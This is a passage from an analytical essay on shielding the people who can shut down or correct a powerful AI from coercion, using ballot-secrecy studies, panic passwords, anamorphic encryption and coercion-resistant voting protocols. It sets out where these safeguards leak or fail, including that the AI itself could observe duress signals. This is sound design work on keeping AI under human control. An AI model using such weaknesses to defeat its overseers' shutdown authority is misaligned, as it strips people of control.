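The official can act only on what she believes about the protocol, so if it is secure but she doubts it, she may obey needlessly. Many Americans have such doubts about their own secret ballot, which is more than a century old. *The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy* (Dowling, Doherty and colleagues, 2019) reports a December 2010 survey in which 12% of respondents believed their choices were not kept secret. When asked about politicians, union officials or their employers, 36% said it would not be very difficult for them to find out how they had voted. On a separate question, 36% of 889 people who had last voted in person thought that elected officials could look up their vote.

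Doubt is more common among people who have never voted. *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2011) reports that 20% of them in the same survey expected their ballot to carry identifying information, compared with 11% of people who had voted. The survey included only 121 people who had never voted, so these figures are rough.

Gerber and colleagues then tested whether such doubts affect behaviour. Shortly before the November 2010 election, they sent 16,556 letters to randomly chosen registered voters in Connecticut, most of them on the letterhead of the state's chief election official. Some letters explained that nobody could match a ballot to a name, or that poll workers were not allowed to ask how people had voted. Others, from the same office, mentioned the election but not secrecy. A large control group received nothing.

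Among recent registrants who had never voted, 17.0% of the control group turned out. The secrecy letters raised turnout in this group by 2.8 to 4.1 percentage points, while letters that did not mention secrecy had no clear effect. The secrecy letters also had no clear effect on people who had voted before. The voting procedure was the same for everyone, so the letters must have worked by changing what people believed or felt about it. But the experiment measured turnout rather than coercion, and some recipients may have worried more about embarrassment than punishment.

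Doubts about ballot secrecy may also change how people vote. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2012) found that social forces appeared to have a greater effect on the choices of people who had these doubts. That finding comes from a regression analysis of survey answers, so it is weaker causal evidence than the Connecticut experiment.

A coercer could exploit such doubts by bluffing. The stranger might tell the official that he has an accomplice among the people who run the gate and will see exactly what she does. If the real δ is 0.01 but she thinks there is a 10% chance that he is telling the truth, her estimate of δ is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. With v = 10, a punishment of about 92 could then deter her, compared with 1,000 if she did not believe him at all. Even if she thought there was only a 1% chance that he was telling the truth, the punishment he needs would fall by roughly half.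 None of these studies recorded a coercer making such a claim, but the surveys suggest that many people would find one plausible.

Correctors would be easier to reassure than an electorate because there are few of them. They could practise evading a colleague who plays the coercer and see whether the colleague can tell. Gerber and colleagues cite an earlier study in which high school students who walked through a mock polling place and practised voting were later more likely to vote. The source of the reassurance may matter too. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2017) considered the evidence strong for government messages about ballot secrecy but inadequate for messages from other groups. A private group's mailing did modestly raise turnout in Wisconsin's 2012 recall election, according to an abstract on Election Law Blog.

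The reassurance also has to be accurate. An official who believes δ is 0.01 when it is 0.27 would be taking a risk with her daughter's life that she might not accept if she knew the true value.

### Coercers who do not see the point, or do not need to

The final step requires the coercer to know about the protection and draw the right conclusion. In *Preventing Coercion in E-Voting*, Jamroga and Tabatabaei model the choice as a game between a coercer and an election authority that acts for society. Suppose the coercer gains 10 from a coerced result but loses 2 in bringing it about, while society loses 1 by protecting the election and 20 from a coerced result. The coercer then gains a net 8 by coercing voters in an unprotected election, but loses 2 if the election is perfectly protected.

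When neither side commits itself in advance, no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the authority expects no coercion, it prefers to save the cost of protection, which gives the coercer a reason to attack. In equilibrium both sides randomise. With these numbers, the authority leaves the election unprotected 20% of the time and the coercer attacks 5% of the time. If the authority publicly commits to protection, the coercer has no reason to attack. Jamroga and Tabatabaei conclude that society is better off announcing its security policy and committing to it. But their model assumes that coercion succeeds only if the coercer can verify the votes, and therefore that a voter who is safe from detection will defy him.

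A coercer may never hear the public announcement of the protocol, or may assume that the officials who describe it are lying. Schelling defends the assumption of rational behaviour as a benchmark for theory, but notes that people depart from it in different ways, including faulty calculation and an inability to receive messages. He adds that some irrationality comes from groups whose members want different things. A faction might understand that threatening a corrector is pointless and still fail to restrain the member who wants to try.

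A coercer who understands the protocol perfectly may also decide to make a threat, because a small chance of success is enough if the prize is large. Suppose a shutdown would be worth 1,000,000 to him and threatening the official costs him 5,000. He gains on average if the threat has more than a 0.5% chance of making her obey. She might obey because she doubts the secrecy, or because even a tiny δ is too much when her daughter's life is at stake. To remove his motive, a protocol would have to make obedience very rare, or make the threat much riskier for him through a high chance of arrest.

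### How far a few correctors resemble an electorate

The Chilean landlords controlled many votes because they already employed the voters. Each vote was worth too little to justify kidnapping a family. A single corrector's decision could stop a power grid or leave a dangerous AI running, so a coercer could justify far more effort for a much lower chance of success. He could also threaten far worse than the loss of a job and a home.

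Someone coercing a corrector would also have fewer people to choose between. If a Chilean municipality had 2,000 other voters, each equally likely to vote either way, and a landlord learned only the total, δ for one worker would be about 0.018. With v = 10, he would need a punishment above roughly 560. He would need only about 37 against one of nine correctors in the same position. A coercer could also ignore how the corrector voted and tie his threat to whether the AI stops.

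Chile is therefore better evidence about routine pressure on a large group than about a kidnapping aimed at one official. It is most relevant if the correctors are several thousand citizens, or if the coercer is an employer who hints at dismissal. Correctors have some advantages over Chilean farm workers. A council can train nine people individually and test whether they believe in the protocol. It can also expect anyone capable of organising a kidnapping to study the protocol beforehand, so a published and independently tested value of δ might influence him, although he would learn from a value of 0.27 that his threat could work.

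## Duress codes and panic passwords

A *duress code* looks like the normal code to an observer but signals to the receiver that someone is coercing the sender. A burglar alarm's duress code is often the normal code with the last two digits swapped. The official in charge of the grid's AI could have a similar pair of codes, and the stranger on the video call could not tell from her typing which one she had used.

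Companies and governments used duress codes for years before anyone published much analysis of them. Clark and Hengartner's *Panic Passwords* (2008) proposed a general model. It defines a *panic password* as a covert message that something is wrong, sent over a channel that the coercer can observe. The receiver can take an *unobserved reaction*, which neither the coercer nor the victim sees, such as alerting the police or discarding a vote. It can also change its *observable response*, which is whatever appears on the victim's screen, for example by reporting that the server is down. Any entry that is neither the real password nor a panic password is invalid and produces an ordinary error message.

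### What the coercer can do and what he wants

Clark and Hengartner make four assumptions about the coercer:

1. He knows how the system works, including that panic passwords exist, but not what the victim's passwords are.
2. He can see what she types, or make her reveal a password and type it himself.
3. He can make her log in repeatedly, with a different password each time, unless the system prevents it. They call this *iteration*.
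4. He can make her write down the passwords she knows and pick from the list at random, so that she cannot control the order. They call this *forced randomisation*.

How much these powers help the coercer depends on the situation, which they describe with four parameters. The first is persistence, or how long the coercer can keep up the pressure. A robber at a cash machine has to leave within minutes, whereas an employer can pressure a worker for months. The second is whether the receiver answers a panic password with a hidden reaction, a visible response or both. The third is the coercer's goal. A burglar has to avoid every silent alarm, because a single one brings the police, but someone forcing a person to vote online can tolerate nine discarded ballots if the tenth counts. The fourth is whether the system has to prevent *screening*, in which the coercer separates real passwords from panic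 ones, or *signalling*, in which the user proves to the coercer that she entered the real one, as a person selling her vote would want to do.

### Two passwords

The burglar alarm uses the simplest scheme, which Clark and Hengartner call *2P*. It has one real password and one panic password. It works fairly well when the panic password raises an alarm that the coercer has to avoid. If he makes his victim enter both passwords, the alarm will go off. His best attack is to make her write both down and then choose one himself at random, which succeeds half the time. With nine panic passwords instead of one, it would succeed one time in ten. Clark and Hengartner think that even the 50% risk would probably deter a burglar.

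The scheme fails if the panic password is meant to stop a command from taking effect. Suppose the official's panic code makes the gate discard her shutdown command. The stranger knows she has two codes, so he makes her enter both, and one of them shuts the AI down.

Clark and Hengartner designed *2P-lock* for a coercer who cannot stay long. If someone enters two different passwords for the same account within a set period, in either order, the system locks the account for longer than he can wait. If the panic password alone caused a lock, he could threaten to hurt the victim whenever the account locked, to force her to use the real one. He can still pick one of the two at random and succeed half the time. He also has an advantage if he knows that she logged in with her real password shortly before he arrived, because any password that then locks the account must be the panic one.

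For a shutdown command, 2P-lock works against a kidnapper who needs the grid down tonight. The official enters her panic code, the AI keeps running, and a two-day lock blocks her regular code until after his deadline. But he can see that she defied him, and he is still holding her family hostage. The lock works even less well for online voting, because the coercer may be a boss or partner who can wait for it to expire. Clark and Hengartner point out that he could also force a voter to lock herself out repeatedly, preventing her from voting at all.

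### More panic passwords than a coercer can use up

A persistent coercer can exhaust a short list of panic passwords. Clark and Hengartner's *P-Compliment* scheme prevents this by treating every password except the real one as a panic password. The victim never runs out, but the system can never report a typing error. If an official mistyped her password while acting freely to correct the AI, she would see a normal confirmation and the gate would discard her command. She would soon notice that a shutdown hadn't happened, but she might not notice for weeks that a monitoring threshold hadn't changed.

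Their *5-Dictionary* scheme reduces this risk. The user chooses five words from a standard dictionary as her password. Any other five dictionary words signal panic, and any entry containing a non-word is invalid. If her password began with "copper window", typing "coppr window" would produce an error, although "copper widow" would still signal duress. A dictionary of 25,000 words allows about 2⁷³ five-word combinations, far too many to guess. Clark and Hengartner expected the scheme to catch many typing errors but had no data to test this. In a graphical version, *5-Click*, the user clicks on one region in each of five pictures, and a different choice of permitted regions signals panic.

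Under 5-Dictionary, a coercer gains nothing by demanding a written list of passwords, because the official can write down twenty sets of five words, leave out the real one, and let him pick. The scheme therefore suits cases where a persistent coercer cannot see what each command does, such as when he dictates a change to the AI's settings or forces one member of a large council to vote his way. It would not protect a lone official whom he has ordered to shut down the grid, because he could see that the power was still on and keep demanding new passwords until it went off. Some voting protocols use fake credentials in a similar way, but with cryptography instead of memorised words.

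Clark and Hengartner also describe a scheme, used by some US government agencies, in which a user logs in with a password and a PIN. The right password with the wrong PIN signals duress. The victim has to reveal her real password to give this signal, so the coercer only has to guess the PIN. If the PIN had four digits, a coercer who could see whether the AI had stopped could try all 10,000 possibilities in turn.

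### What the gate should do with the signal

When a panic password arrives, the gate could void the command, raise an alarm, freeze all commands, or make the command look as if it had worked.

Voiding a command works best when the coercer cannot easily check its effects, as with a change to one setting among hundreds. If a coercer orders a lone official to shut the AI down, letting the shutdown go ahead while raising a silent alarm is probably safest for her family, and the public can tolerate the shutdown if operators can run the grid without the AI for a few hours. If the coercer dictates a settings change instead, the gate could both void the command and raise the alarm, because the coercer would have trouble noticing either unless the police revealed it.

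Freezing all commands until someone has checked on the corrector in person guards against anything a coercer might order, but it also gives anyone who wants the AI left alone a way to block corrections. A coercer could order a corrector to send a command and count on her to signal duress, and a corrupt corrector could trigger the freeze herself. If each freeze lasted 24 hours, one signal a day would block corrections indefinitely. The gate could instead freeze only the credential that sent the signal. A coercer would then have to freeze five credentials to prevent a shutdown by a council of nine that needs five votes. That does not help when one official holds the authority alone. Exempting shutdowns from the freeze would prevent anyone from using it to keep the AI running, but it would leave forced shutdowns unprotected.

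Simulating success is difficult. Clark and Hengartner consider a server that shows false data to anyone who logs in with a panic password. The coercer can make the victim log in with two different passwords, and if the results differ, at least one is false. If the server has a limited stock of false data, some of it will eventually appear under more than one password. Only one password leads to the real data, so the coercer can rule out anything that repeats. Clark and Hengartner leave a general solution to future work. A confirmation screen is easier to fake than a database, since every command can produce the same one. But the stranger could test a supposed exemption from monitoring by doing something that the monitoring ought to catch, and he could check for a blackout by looking out of the window.

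A response that the coercer notices can also bring punishment, especially if he has legal authority. GrapheneOS, an operating system for phones, lets owners set a duress PIN that erases the phone. In 2026, US prosecutors charged a man with destroying property to prevent its seizure, alleging that he gave border officers such a PIN.

None of these reactions helps a corrector under orders to send nothing, because she never reaches the password prompt.

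### False alarms

People also enter panic passwords by mistake. Suppose correctors send 1,000 commands, of which 1% contain a typo that signals duress and 0.1% are sent under coercion. The gate then receives about ten false signals and one true one, so only about 9% of the signals are genuine. If every signal froze a credential for 24 hours, the false ones would lock correctors out for a total of about ten days.

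Reducing mistakes to 0.1% would leave one false signal for each true one. The traditional burglar alarm code is a poor choice because it is easy to swap two adjacent digits by mistake. The gate could also ask for the password twice with every command, since asking again only after a panic password would reveal that the corrector had used one. If mistakes were independent, she would make two in a row only once in 10,000 commands, and true signals would outnumber false ones by ten to one. But someone who had confused her two codes would probably make the same mistake both times.

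There is little evidence from real alarms. In 2009 the US Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study whether cash machines should accept an emergency PIN that calls the police. The FTC's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010) found that no cash machine had ever used one, despite a rumour that entering a PIN backwards would work. An inventor had patented a backwards-PIN system in 1998, with a workaround for PINs such as 2222 and 4334, which read the same in both directions. No bank adopted it, and banks in Kansas turned down a free trial.

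The nearest thing to a field test was a set of visible alarm buttons that Wells Fargo fitted to several cash machines in Oakland, California, in the early 1990s. The buttons produced 500 alarms in less than six months, none of them genuine, and the police asked the bank to remove them. A secret PIN would produce fewer prank and accidental alarms than a button that any passer-by can press, but crime at cash machines is so rare that false alarms could easily outnumber real ones. The FTC cites estimates ranging from one crime per million transactions to one per 3.5 million. If customers entered an emergency PIN by mistake once in 10,000 transactions, there would be at least 100 false alarms for every crime.

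Banks also feared that a frightened customer would fumble the PIN, and that the robber would think she was stalling and hurt her. FTC staff found no evidence for or against this, since nobody had used the system. They noted that robbers could strike after the withdrawal instead, as some research suggests most already did, and that police reached only about a quarter of reported robberies within five minutes. They doubted that the benefits would exceed the costs but thought the evidence was too weak to reach a definite conclusion. Some of these problems would be smaller for correctors, because a council can drill nine people until they enter the code without hesitation, and police have more time to respond to a kidnapping, which usually lasts longer than a robbery.

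*The Password You Hope You Never Use* (2025) reports a survey of 281 people, who saw a use for duress passwords in personal accounts such as banking and in critical societal systems and institutions, where a successful attack could do great harm. A credential that can shut down a power grid's AI would belong to the second group. But the respondents' opinions about where duress passwords would be useful are weak evidence about whether a terrified person could remember and enter one.

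### Receivers who ignore or betray the signal

During the Second World War, the Special Operations Executive (SOE), a British organisation that ran agents in occupied Europe, gave its wireless operators *security checks*, which were agreed peculiarities, such as deliberate mistakes, that marked a message as genuine. A captured operator could warn London by leaving them out. One operator, H. M. G. Lauwers, parachuted into the Netherlands in late 1941 and was captured by the Germans, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *British Secret Service Mr H M G Lauwers*. His captors made him keep transmitting. His messages lacked the proper security check, but London ignored this and went on sending agents, weapons and supplies, which the Germans captured. About fifty of the agents died.

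Hugh van der Mandele suggests that psychologists would probably diagnose "tunnel vision", a reluctance to consider alternatives to one's preferred explanation, where others see stupidity. By his account, SOE had few other valuable assets until March 1943, which may have made it harder to accept that the Dutch operation had failed. He adds, citing the historian M. R. D. Foot, that the Dutch section was not the only one to miss signs that the Germans had taken control of SOE wireless sets.

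A missing check is an ambiguous warning, because a tired operator can forget it. Staff at a gate that produced ten false signals for each true one would soon expect the next signal to be false. The council could make the gate respond automatically so that nobody could dismiss a warning, but then every false signal would have its full effect. Or it could keep human judgement and test it with unannounced practice signals.

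The receiver may also be dishonest. Clark and Hengartner assume an honest one but acknowledge that this is not always realistic. A colleague who ran the gate could see which password the official had used and tell the kidnapper. The AI could see it too, unless the designers hid the signal from it. The official would want proof that the gate had discarded her forced command, but the kidnapper could use the same proof to learn that she had used the duress password. Clark and Hengartner leave this conflict unresolved.

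If the official can reset her password by answering security questions, the stranger can also force her to answer them. For serious uses, Clark and Hengartner see no alternative to having people create and reset their passwords in a controlled place where nobody can coerce them.

### Hidden signals when the coercer holds the keys

A state that seized the gate could look up what each password meant, so a panic password would no longer protect anyone. *Anamorphic encryption*, which the cryptographers Persiano, Phan and Yung introduced in 2022, could still let the official warn somebody else. *Anamorphic Encryption with CCA Security* (2026) explains that ordinary encryption protects privacy only if senders can freely choose what to write and receivers can keep their private keys secret. Anamorphic encryption is for people under a dictator who can take away these freedoms. It hides a second message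 inside the output of a standard encryption system, because a new system built for secret messages would arouse his suspicion. *Anamorphic Encryption, Revisited*, by Banfi, Gegier and colleagues, examines a setting in which the dictator has the receiver's private key but lacks another key that the sender and receiver share.

The random number in each encryption can serve as the hiding place. Giustolisi, Rakeei and Lenzini, in *Anamorphic Voting*, show how to do this with two ElGamal messages. Suppose that a court keeps a private number d and publishes D = gᵈ, and that everyone knows the number w means "I am under duress". The official signals to the court in three steps:

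1. She encrypts the command that the coercer dictated, using a random number r. The first part of the result is gʳ.
2. She encrypts a second dictated message, such as a confirmation. In place of a new random number she uses t = H(gʷ·Dʳ), where H is a public scrambling function whose output looks random.
3. The court raises gʳ to the power d, which gives Dʳ. It then calculates t for itself and checks whether gᵗ matches the first part of her second message.

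Working modulo the prime 23 with g = 2, let d = 7, so D = 13. If r = 4, the first message begins with 16, and Dʳ is 18. If w = 1, then gʷ·Dʳ is 36, which reduces to 13. If H maps 13 to 9, the second message begins with 2⁹, which reduces to 6. The court sees 16 and 6, repeats the calculation with its private number, and recognises the signal. The coercer can decrypt both messages with the gate's key, but he finds only what he dictated.

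Giustolisi and colleagues show that several existing voting systems could carry hidden messages, including Estonia's, where a voter could use two ballots because the system lets people vote again. The method needs no private or anonymous channel, whereas receipt-free and coercion-resistant schemes need one at some point. But it achieves less, because the regime still counts the vote it forced and only an independent auditor learns what the voter wanted. Similarly, the court would learn that the official was under duress, but the gate would still carry out the shutdown. *Anamorphic E-Voting* (Michalas, 2026) proposes hiding a fake vote alongside the real one, so that a voter can vote as she prefers and still give a vote buyer proof of compliance.

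The official also has to control her own random numbers. If the coercer makes her reveal r, he can calculate Dʳ from the court's published D and test for the signal himself. If he chooses both random numbers, she has no way to hide a signal. She would also need a device to do the arithmetic. Giustolisi and colleagues note that one of their methods might require an Estonian voter to install a modified signing app, and a coercer who searched her phone could find it. A council could avoid this by building the feature into every corrector's standard software and letting a panic password switch it on.

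A coercer who can replace the encryption system may be able to eliminate hidden signals. *Anamorphic-Resistant Encryption; Or Why the Encryption Debate is Still Alive* (Dodis and Goldin, 2025) challenged the common belief among cryptographers that any secure encryption leaves room for such signals, and Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues (2025) built encryption systems that provably cannot carry them. A state that took over the gate could install one of these systems, so the court would have to treat an unexplained change of encryption system as a possible sign of duress.

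## Fake credentials that silently void a coerced command

A panic password protects the official only if the people who run the gate are honest, because they can see which password she typed. A *fake credential* offers the same protection but requires less trust in them. It looks valid to a coercer, but the gate silently discards any command that carries it, and nobody at the gate can tell whose command it was. Juels and colleagues built their 2005 voting protocol around this idea, and Cortier and colleagues say it is still the reference for designing coercion-resistant schemes.

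### From registration to the count

Suppose the council of nine correctors uses the 2005 protocol to vote on whether to stop the AI. A registrar picks a long random number σ (sigma) for each corrector and gives it to her in private. This is her real credential, and she can use it in many votes. The registrar also encrypts σ with the trustees' public key and publishes the result next to the corrector's name on the bulletin board. Everyone can see that nine people hold credentials, but decrypting one would take a majority of the trustees.

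To vote, a corrector encrypts her choice and her σ separately and posts both with zero-knowledge proofs. The proofs show that she knows what she encrypted and that her choice is one of the permitted options. They also include an identifier for the current vote, so nobody can repost her "shut down" from last month's board. She posts the entry unsigned over an *anonymous channel*, which hides the sender. Juels and colleagues suggest public terminals in libraries and internet cafés, or a network of mixing servers. Anyone can post an entry, including a coercer.

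When voting closes, the trustees process the board in five steps:

1. They check the proofs and discard any entry that fails.
2. They compare the encrypted credentials in pairs. If two entries carry the same credential, they keep only one of them, for example the later one.
3. They send the remaining entries through the mixing servers, which keep each choice together with its credential.
4. They mix the published list of credentials as well, compare each entry with it, and discard every entry whose credential is not on the list.
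5. They decrypt the choices in the entries that are left and count them.

The second and fourth steps use a *plaintext equivalence test*, which shows whether two encrypted numbers are equal and reveals nothing else. The trustees divide one encryption by the other, which gives an encryption of the ratio. They raise this to a secret random power and decrypt the result together. The result is 1 if the numbers are equal, because every power of 1 is 1, and otherwise it is another number that looks random.

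This example reuses the prime 23 and the public key 18 from the earlier ElGamal example. Suppose a corrector's real credential is 3, encrypted as (16, 12) on the list and as (6, 13) in her entry. Dividing the entry by the list gives (9, 3), which decrypts to 1. If the entry instead carried the fake credential 8, encrypted as (4, 16), the division would give (6, 9), which decrypts to 18. The trustees raise this ratio to a secret power to disguise it, so if the power is 3, they see 13 instead of 18.

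A corrector can therefore answer a coercer's demand for σ with any random number of the right form. If he asks again, she has to repeat the same number. He cannot check it against the published list unless he controls a majority of the trustees.

### One correction from start to finish

Ruth, the official, sits on a council whose vote closes at six in the evening. By noon, four of her eight colleagues have posted "shut down" and four have posted "continue", so her vote will decide. Karl, the stranger, wants the AI shut down. He orders Ruth to read out her credential on the video call, and she reads him a fake she memorised months ago. He encrypts "shut down" with it, posts the entry himself, and sees it appear on the board.

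At three o'clock Ruth gets a few minutes alone, as every scheme of this kind assumes she will, and posts "continue" with her real credential. Her colleagues have also posted three dummy entries with made-up credentials during the day.

At six the board holds thirteen entries. No two carry the same credential, so the trustees have no repeats to remove. After the mixing, nobody can tell which entry was Karl's. Nine entries match the list. The trustees discard the other four without decrypting the commands in them, then count four votes to shut down and five to continue, so the AI keeps running. If Ruth had given Karl her real credential and posted nothing herself, the shutdown would have passed by five votes to four.

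Karl sees that the trustees discarded four entries, but he does not know whether his was one of them. He can still draw conclusions from the vote count. If Ruth held the authority alone, he would know she had used a fake credential because the AI would still be running.

Elections close on a fixed date, but the council may need to act on an emergency before six. It could close a vote every ten minutes, but most of those votes would contain few or no entries, and each would need its own dummies.

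### The cost of comparing every pair

The second step requires n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n entries, so the work grows with the square of the number of entries. The fourth step requires at most one more comparison for each pairing of an entry with a listed credential. Juels and colleagues concede that this makes their protocol practical only for small elections. With a million voters casting one ballot each, the two steps could take 1.5 trillion comparisons, or nearly 48 years at 1,000 comparisons a second. Ruth's thirteen entries need at most 195 comparisons, which would take about a fifth of a second.

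Civitas, a 2008 system that Clarkson, Chong and Myers based on the protocol, also requires a quadratic amount of computation. Keeler and Smyth list a later design, Athena, whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of ballots. A few dozen correctors would not need Athena for their own commands.

Anyone can post anonymously, so someone who wanted to keep the AI running could post a million worthless entries just before the vote closed. The pairwise comparisons alone would take about 16 years at the same speed. Juels and colleagues leave such attacks out of their analysis. The council could accept entries only from terminals in a few buildings that hundreds of people use, but a coercer would then know which buildings to watch.

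### What the discarded commands reveal

With so few correctors, the number of discarded commands matters more than the work of finding them. Anyone can check the trustees' comparisons, so everybody learns how many entries they discard. Suppose nobody had posted dummies. If Ruth had obeyed Karl, the board would have held nine entries and the trustees would have discarded none. Because she defied him, it would have held ten and they would have discarded one. Karl would know for certain that she had given him a fake, so δ would be 1.

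The security proof for the 2005 protocol does not rule this out, because it compares the real coercer with an ideal one who sees both the tally and the number of ballots with invalid credentials. In a large election that number reveals little, provided other people also post invalid ballots. Juels and colleagues suggest that voters, officials or even outsiders could ensure this by adding *chaff*, meaning blank or invalid ballots. A small council would have to add chaff to every vote.

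The amount also has to be unpredictable. If Ruth's colleagues always posted exactly three dummies, Karl would expect three discarded entries and notice the fourth. Suppose instead that a trustee adds a random number of dummies between 0 and K, with every number equally likely. If Ruth obeys, the trustees discard between 0 and K entries. If she defies Karl, they discard between 1 and K + 1. The two ranges differ only at their ends, so

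δ = 1/(K + 1).

A range of 0 to 99 gives δ = 0.01. Several trustees could each add a random number of dummies, and δ would be no higher than 0.01 as long as one of them kept their number secret. They would also have to spread the dummies through the day, since Karl could subtract a block of entries that appeared together at one minute to six.

A δ of 0.01 would defeat many ordinary threats, but the earlier kidnapping example required δ below 0.00001, which means K would have to be at least 100,000. A typical vote would then contain about 50,000 dummies and require 1.25 billion pairwise comparisons, which would take about two weeks at 1,000 a second. So the quadratic growth in comparisons does matter if the council wants to protect Ruth against the worst threats. The extra dummies would be wasted if the council kept publishing its vote count, which leaks far more.

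The board also creates a risk that outlasts the vote. Keeler and Smyth point out that schemes built on ElGamal encryption are vulnerable to quantum computers. A state could copy the board today, decrypt it once a powerful enough quantum computer exists, and match every past command to a name on the list. The correctors of an AI steward may serve for decades, so a coercer could credibly threaten to find out later what they did.

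### Repeated commands

Removing repeats also leaks information. The earlier example, in which only one candidate's supporters voted twice, was contrived, but Ruth could face a more ordinary version. Suppose she posted "continue" at nine in the morning, before Karl took her family, and Karl knows she voted. He posts "shut down" with the credential she gives him and waits for the second step. If the credential were real, it would match the one in her morning entry, and the trustees would publicly remove one of the two entries. A fake would match nothing, so Karl would know that she had lied.

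Others noticed a problem with repeat ballots before Cortier and colleagues did. Finogina and Herranz, in *Coercion-Resistant Cast-as-Intended Verifiability for Computationally Limited Voters*, credit an earlier paper, which described it as the "1009 attack". *Usable JCJ*, which examines a version of the protocol that stores credentials on smart cards, also reports an attack based on removing duplicate ballots.

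Cortier and colleagues propose a repaired variant of the protocol, called CHide. Its key property is *cleansing-hiding*, meaning that the trustees remove repeats and fakes without revealing more than they must. In principle, they could calculate an encrypted 1 for each entry that counts and an encrypted 0 for each that does not, then multiply each vote by that number before adding up the total, so that nobody would see which credentials matched. Cortier and colleagues prove that CHide is coercion resistant under a definition that allows for people who vote again and officials who add fake ballots. According to an earlier version of their abstract, the 2005 protocol meets only a slightly weaker definition that permits the leak.

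CHide would stop Karl from testing the credential against Ruth's morning entry, but he could still see how many entries the board holds. If it holds ten and only nine votes count, he can tell that one entry was either a repeat or a fake. The council would therefore still need chaff, although a repeat entry from an honest corrector who changed her mind would now also give Ruth some cover.

### Registrars who keep the real credentials

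All of this assumes the registrar gave Ruth her real credential and gave it to nobody else. A corrupt registrar could sell Karl a copy, which would let him recognise a fake and vote in her place. Or the registrar could keep the real credential and give Ruth a fake, and the gate would then discard everything she sent. A registrar who did this to five of the nine correctors would control the council's decisions. Juels and colleagues assume a trustworthy registrar, and remark that an election without one would have worse problems than coercion.

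Ruth cannot simply check her credential with the gate, because Karl could do the same with the one she gave him. Juels and colleagues suggest that officials could one day let voters confirm that their votes had counted, and send false confirmations to anyone who asked with a fake credential. That would prevent Karl from learning that his credential was fake, but a corrector whom the registrar had cheated with a fake credential would also receive a false confirmation.

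One remedy is to divide the registrar's job among several officials, as Civitas does, so that voters need not rely on any one of them. *TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) considers this impractical for the public, because voters would ideally have to visit several offices and could not safely bring a trusted device, since a coercer could order them to record the session on it. A group of only nine correctors could manage the visits.

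But lying is riskier with several registrars. If each one supplies a share of σ, Ruth can create a fake by altering one share, but a registrar whom Karl has bribed can tell him whether its own share is correct. Juels and colleagues note that she needs to know which registrars are corrupt unless she can erase her records of the session. If one of three is corrupt and she alters a share at random, Karl has a one-in-three chance of catching her.

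Caveat Coercitor, a system discussed in *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (Ali and Murray, 2016), addresses corrupt registrars and leaked credentials. It aims for coercion evidence rather than coercion resistance, so it would help the council notice a problem but would not keep Ruth's defiance secret.

TRIP uses a single registration office that voters do not have to trust. A voter identifies herself, leaves her electronic devices outside, and enters a booth containing a touchscreen kiosk, a pen and a stack of envelopes. Each envelope has a different code printed on it. She gets her real credential in three steps:

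1. The kiosk prints a code on a paper receipt.
2. She picks an envelope at random and scans its code.
3. The kiosk prints two more codes. She tears off the receipt and puts it in the envelope.

To make a fake credential, she scans an envelope first, and the kiosk then prints all three codes at once. She can make several, and she marks the envelopes with the pen to tell them apart.

The order matters because the codes contain a zero-knowledge proof that the credential matches the encrypted one on the public list. In the notation used earlier, the first code commits the kiosk to a number a, the envelope supplies the challenge c, and the last codes contain the answer z. If the kiosk receives c before it prints a, it can fabricate a proof that passes every check, but if it has to print a first, it can cheat only by guessing which envelope she will pick.

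Ruth knows which credential is real because she watched the kiosk print it, but the paper does not record the order. Karl could not tell which is real by examining both receipts, even with the best equipment. On her way out, Ruth shows either credential to an official. Later she activates the real one on a device she trusts and shreds the paper.

For people who cannot hide even a slip of paper from a coercer, TRIP offers a "standing vote", in which the voter delegates her real vote to a well-known body, such as a political party, and leaves the booth with only fake credentials. Ruth could delegate hers to a colleague. She would then have to trust the kiosk, and a coercer who guessed what she had done could pressure the colleague instead. TRIP later became part of a complete voting system called Votegral.

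### How well people manage fake credentials

Merino and colleagues first tried TRIP on 41 doctoral students at one university, and 42.5% of the participants graded its usability B or higher. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (Merino, Azhir and colleagues, 2024) reports a later, larger study of 150 people aged 19 to 83, who were recruited in a suburban park in Boston and paid $20 each. Participants watched a short video, used a mock kiosk to create their credentials, activated the real one on a phone, and cast a vote in a non-political election. The researchers randomly divided them into five groups of 30. One group dealt only with real credentials, and the other four also learned about fakes.

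Without help, 95% of participants created their credentials, and 87% both created and activated them. Of the 120 who learned about fake credentials, about 96% seemed to understand what they were for, and 53% said they would make some in a real election. The ordinary group with fakes gave the system an average usability score of 70.4 out of 100, compared with 69.6 from the group without them. The average across other products is 68.

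Voting with the right credential proved harder. Of the 92 people who made at least one fake, nine failed to vote with their real credential when the researchers asked them to. One had thrown it away by mistake. The other eight had marked their envelopes clearly, and the researchers could not determine why they failed. The researchers suggest that some may have seen the researcher beside them as a potential coercer and used the fake on purpose. Counting these failures, 83% of all participants completed the process correctly.

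An error rate of about 10% would be serious for a council. If exactly five of the nine correctors wanted to stop the AI and each had a 10% chance of using a fake by mistake, the shutdown would fail 41% of the time. With seven in favour, it would fail less than 3% of the time, because two mistakes would still leave five valid votes. Trained correctors could practise, and should make fewer mistakes than people who have watched a six-minute video. But the gate could not warn a corrector about her mistake without also warning a coercer that he had a fake. The smart-card version of the protocol has the same problem, because a wrong PIN produces a fake credential, and *Usable JCJ* notes that people often mistype PINs.

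The study also tested whether people would notice a corrupt registrar. For two of the five groups, the kiosk asked for the envelope before printing the first code, so the supposedly real credential was a fake. Of the participants who had watched the ordinary video, 10% reported the kiosk to the researcher, compared with 47% of those whose video had warned them about a hacked kiosk and shown them how to spot one. A few more in each group mentioned it only in the survey afterwards. Groups that saw the warning gave the system lower usability scores, but the differences were not statistically significant.

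In an election, even a 10% reporting rate would probably be enough, because a registrar who cheated hundreds of voters would almost certainly meet somebody who complained. A council is too small to rely on this. If a kiosk cheated five correctors and each had a 47% chance of reporting it, there would be about a 4% chance that nobody did. If each had only a 10% chance, that figure would rise to 59%. A registrar who needed only Ruth's credential would succeed more than half the time even if she had seen the warning. The council could reduce this risk by rehearsing the correct order with each corrector just before she entered the booth, and by having her register again every year, so that a dishonest kiosk would have to deceive her repeatedly.

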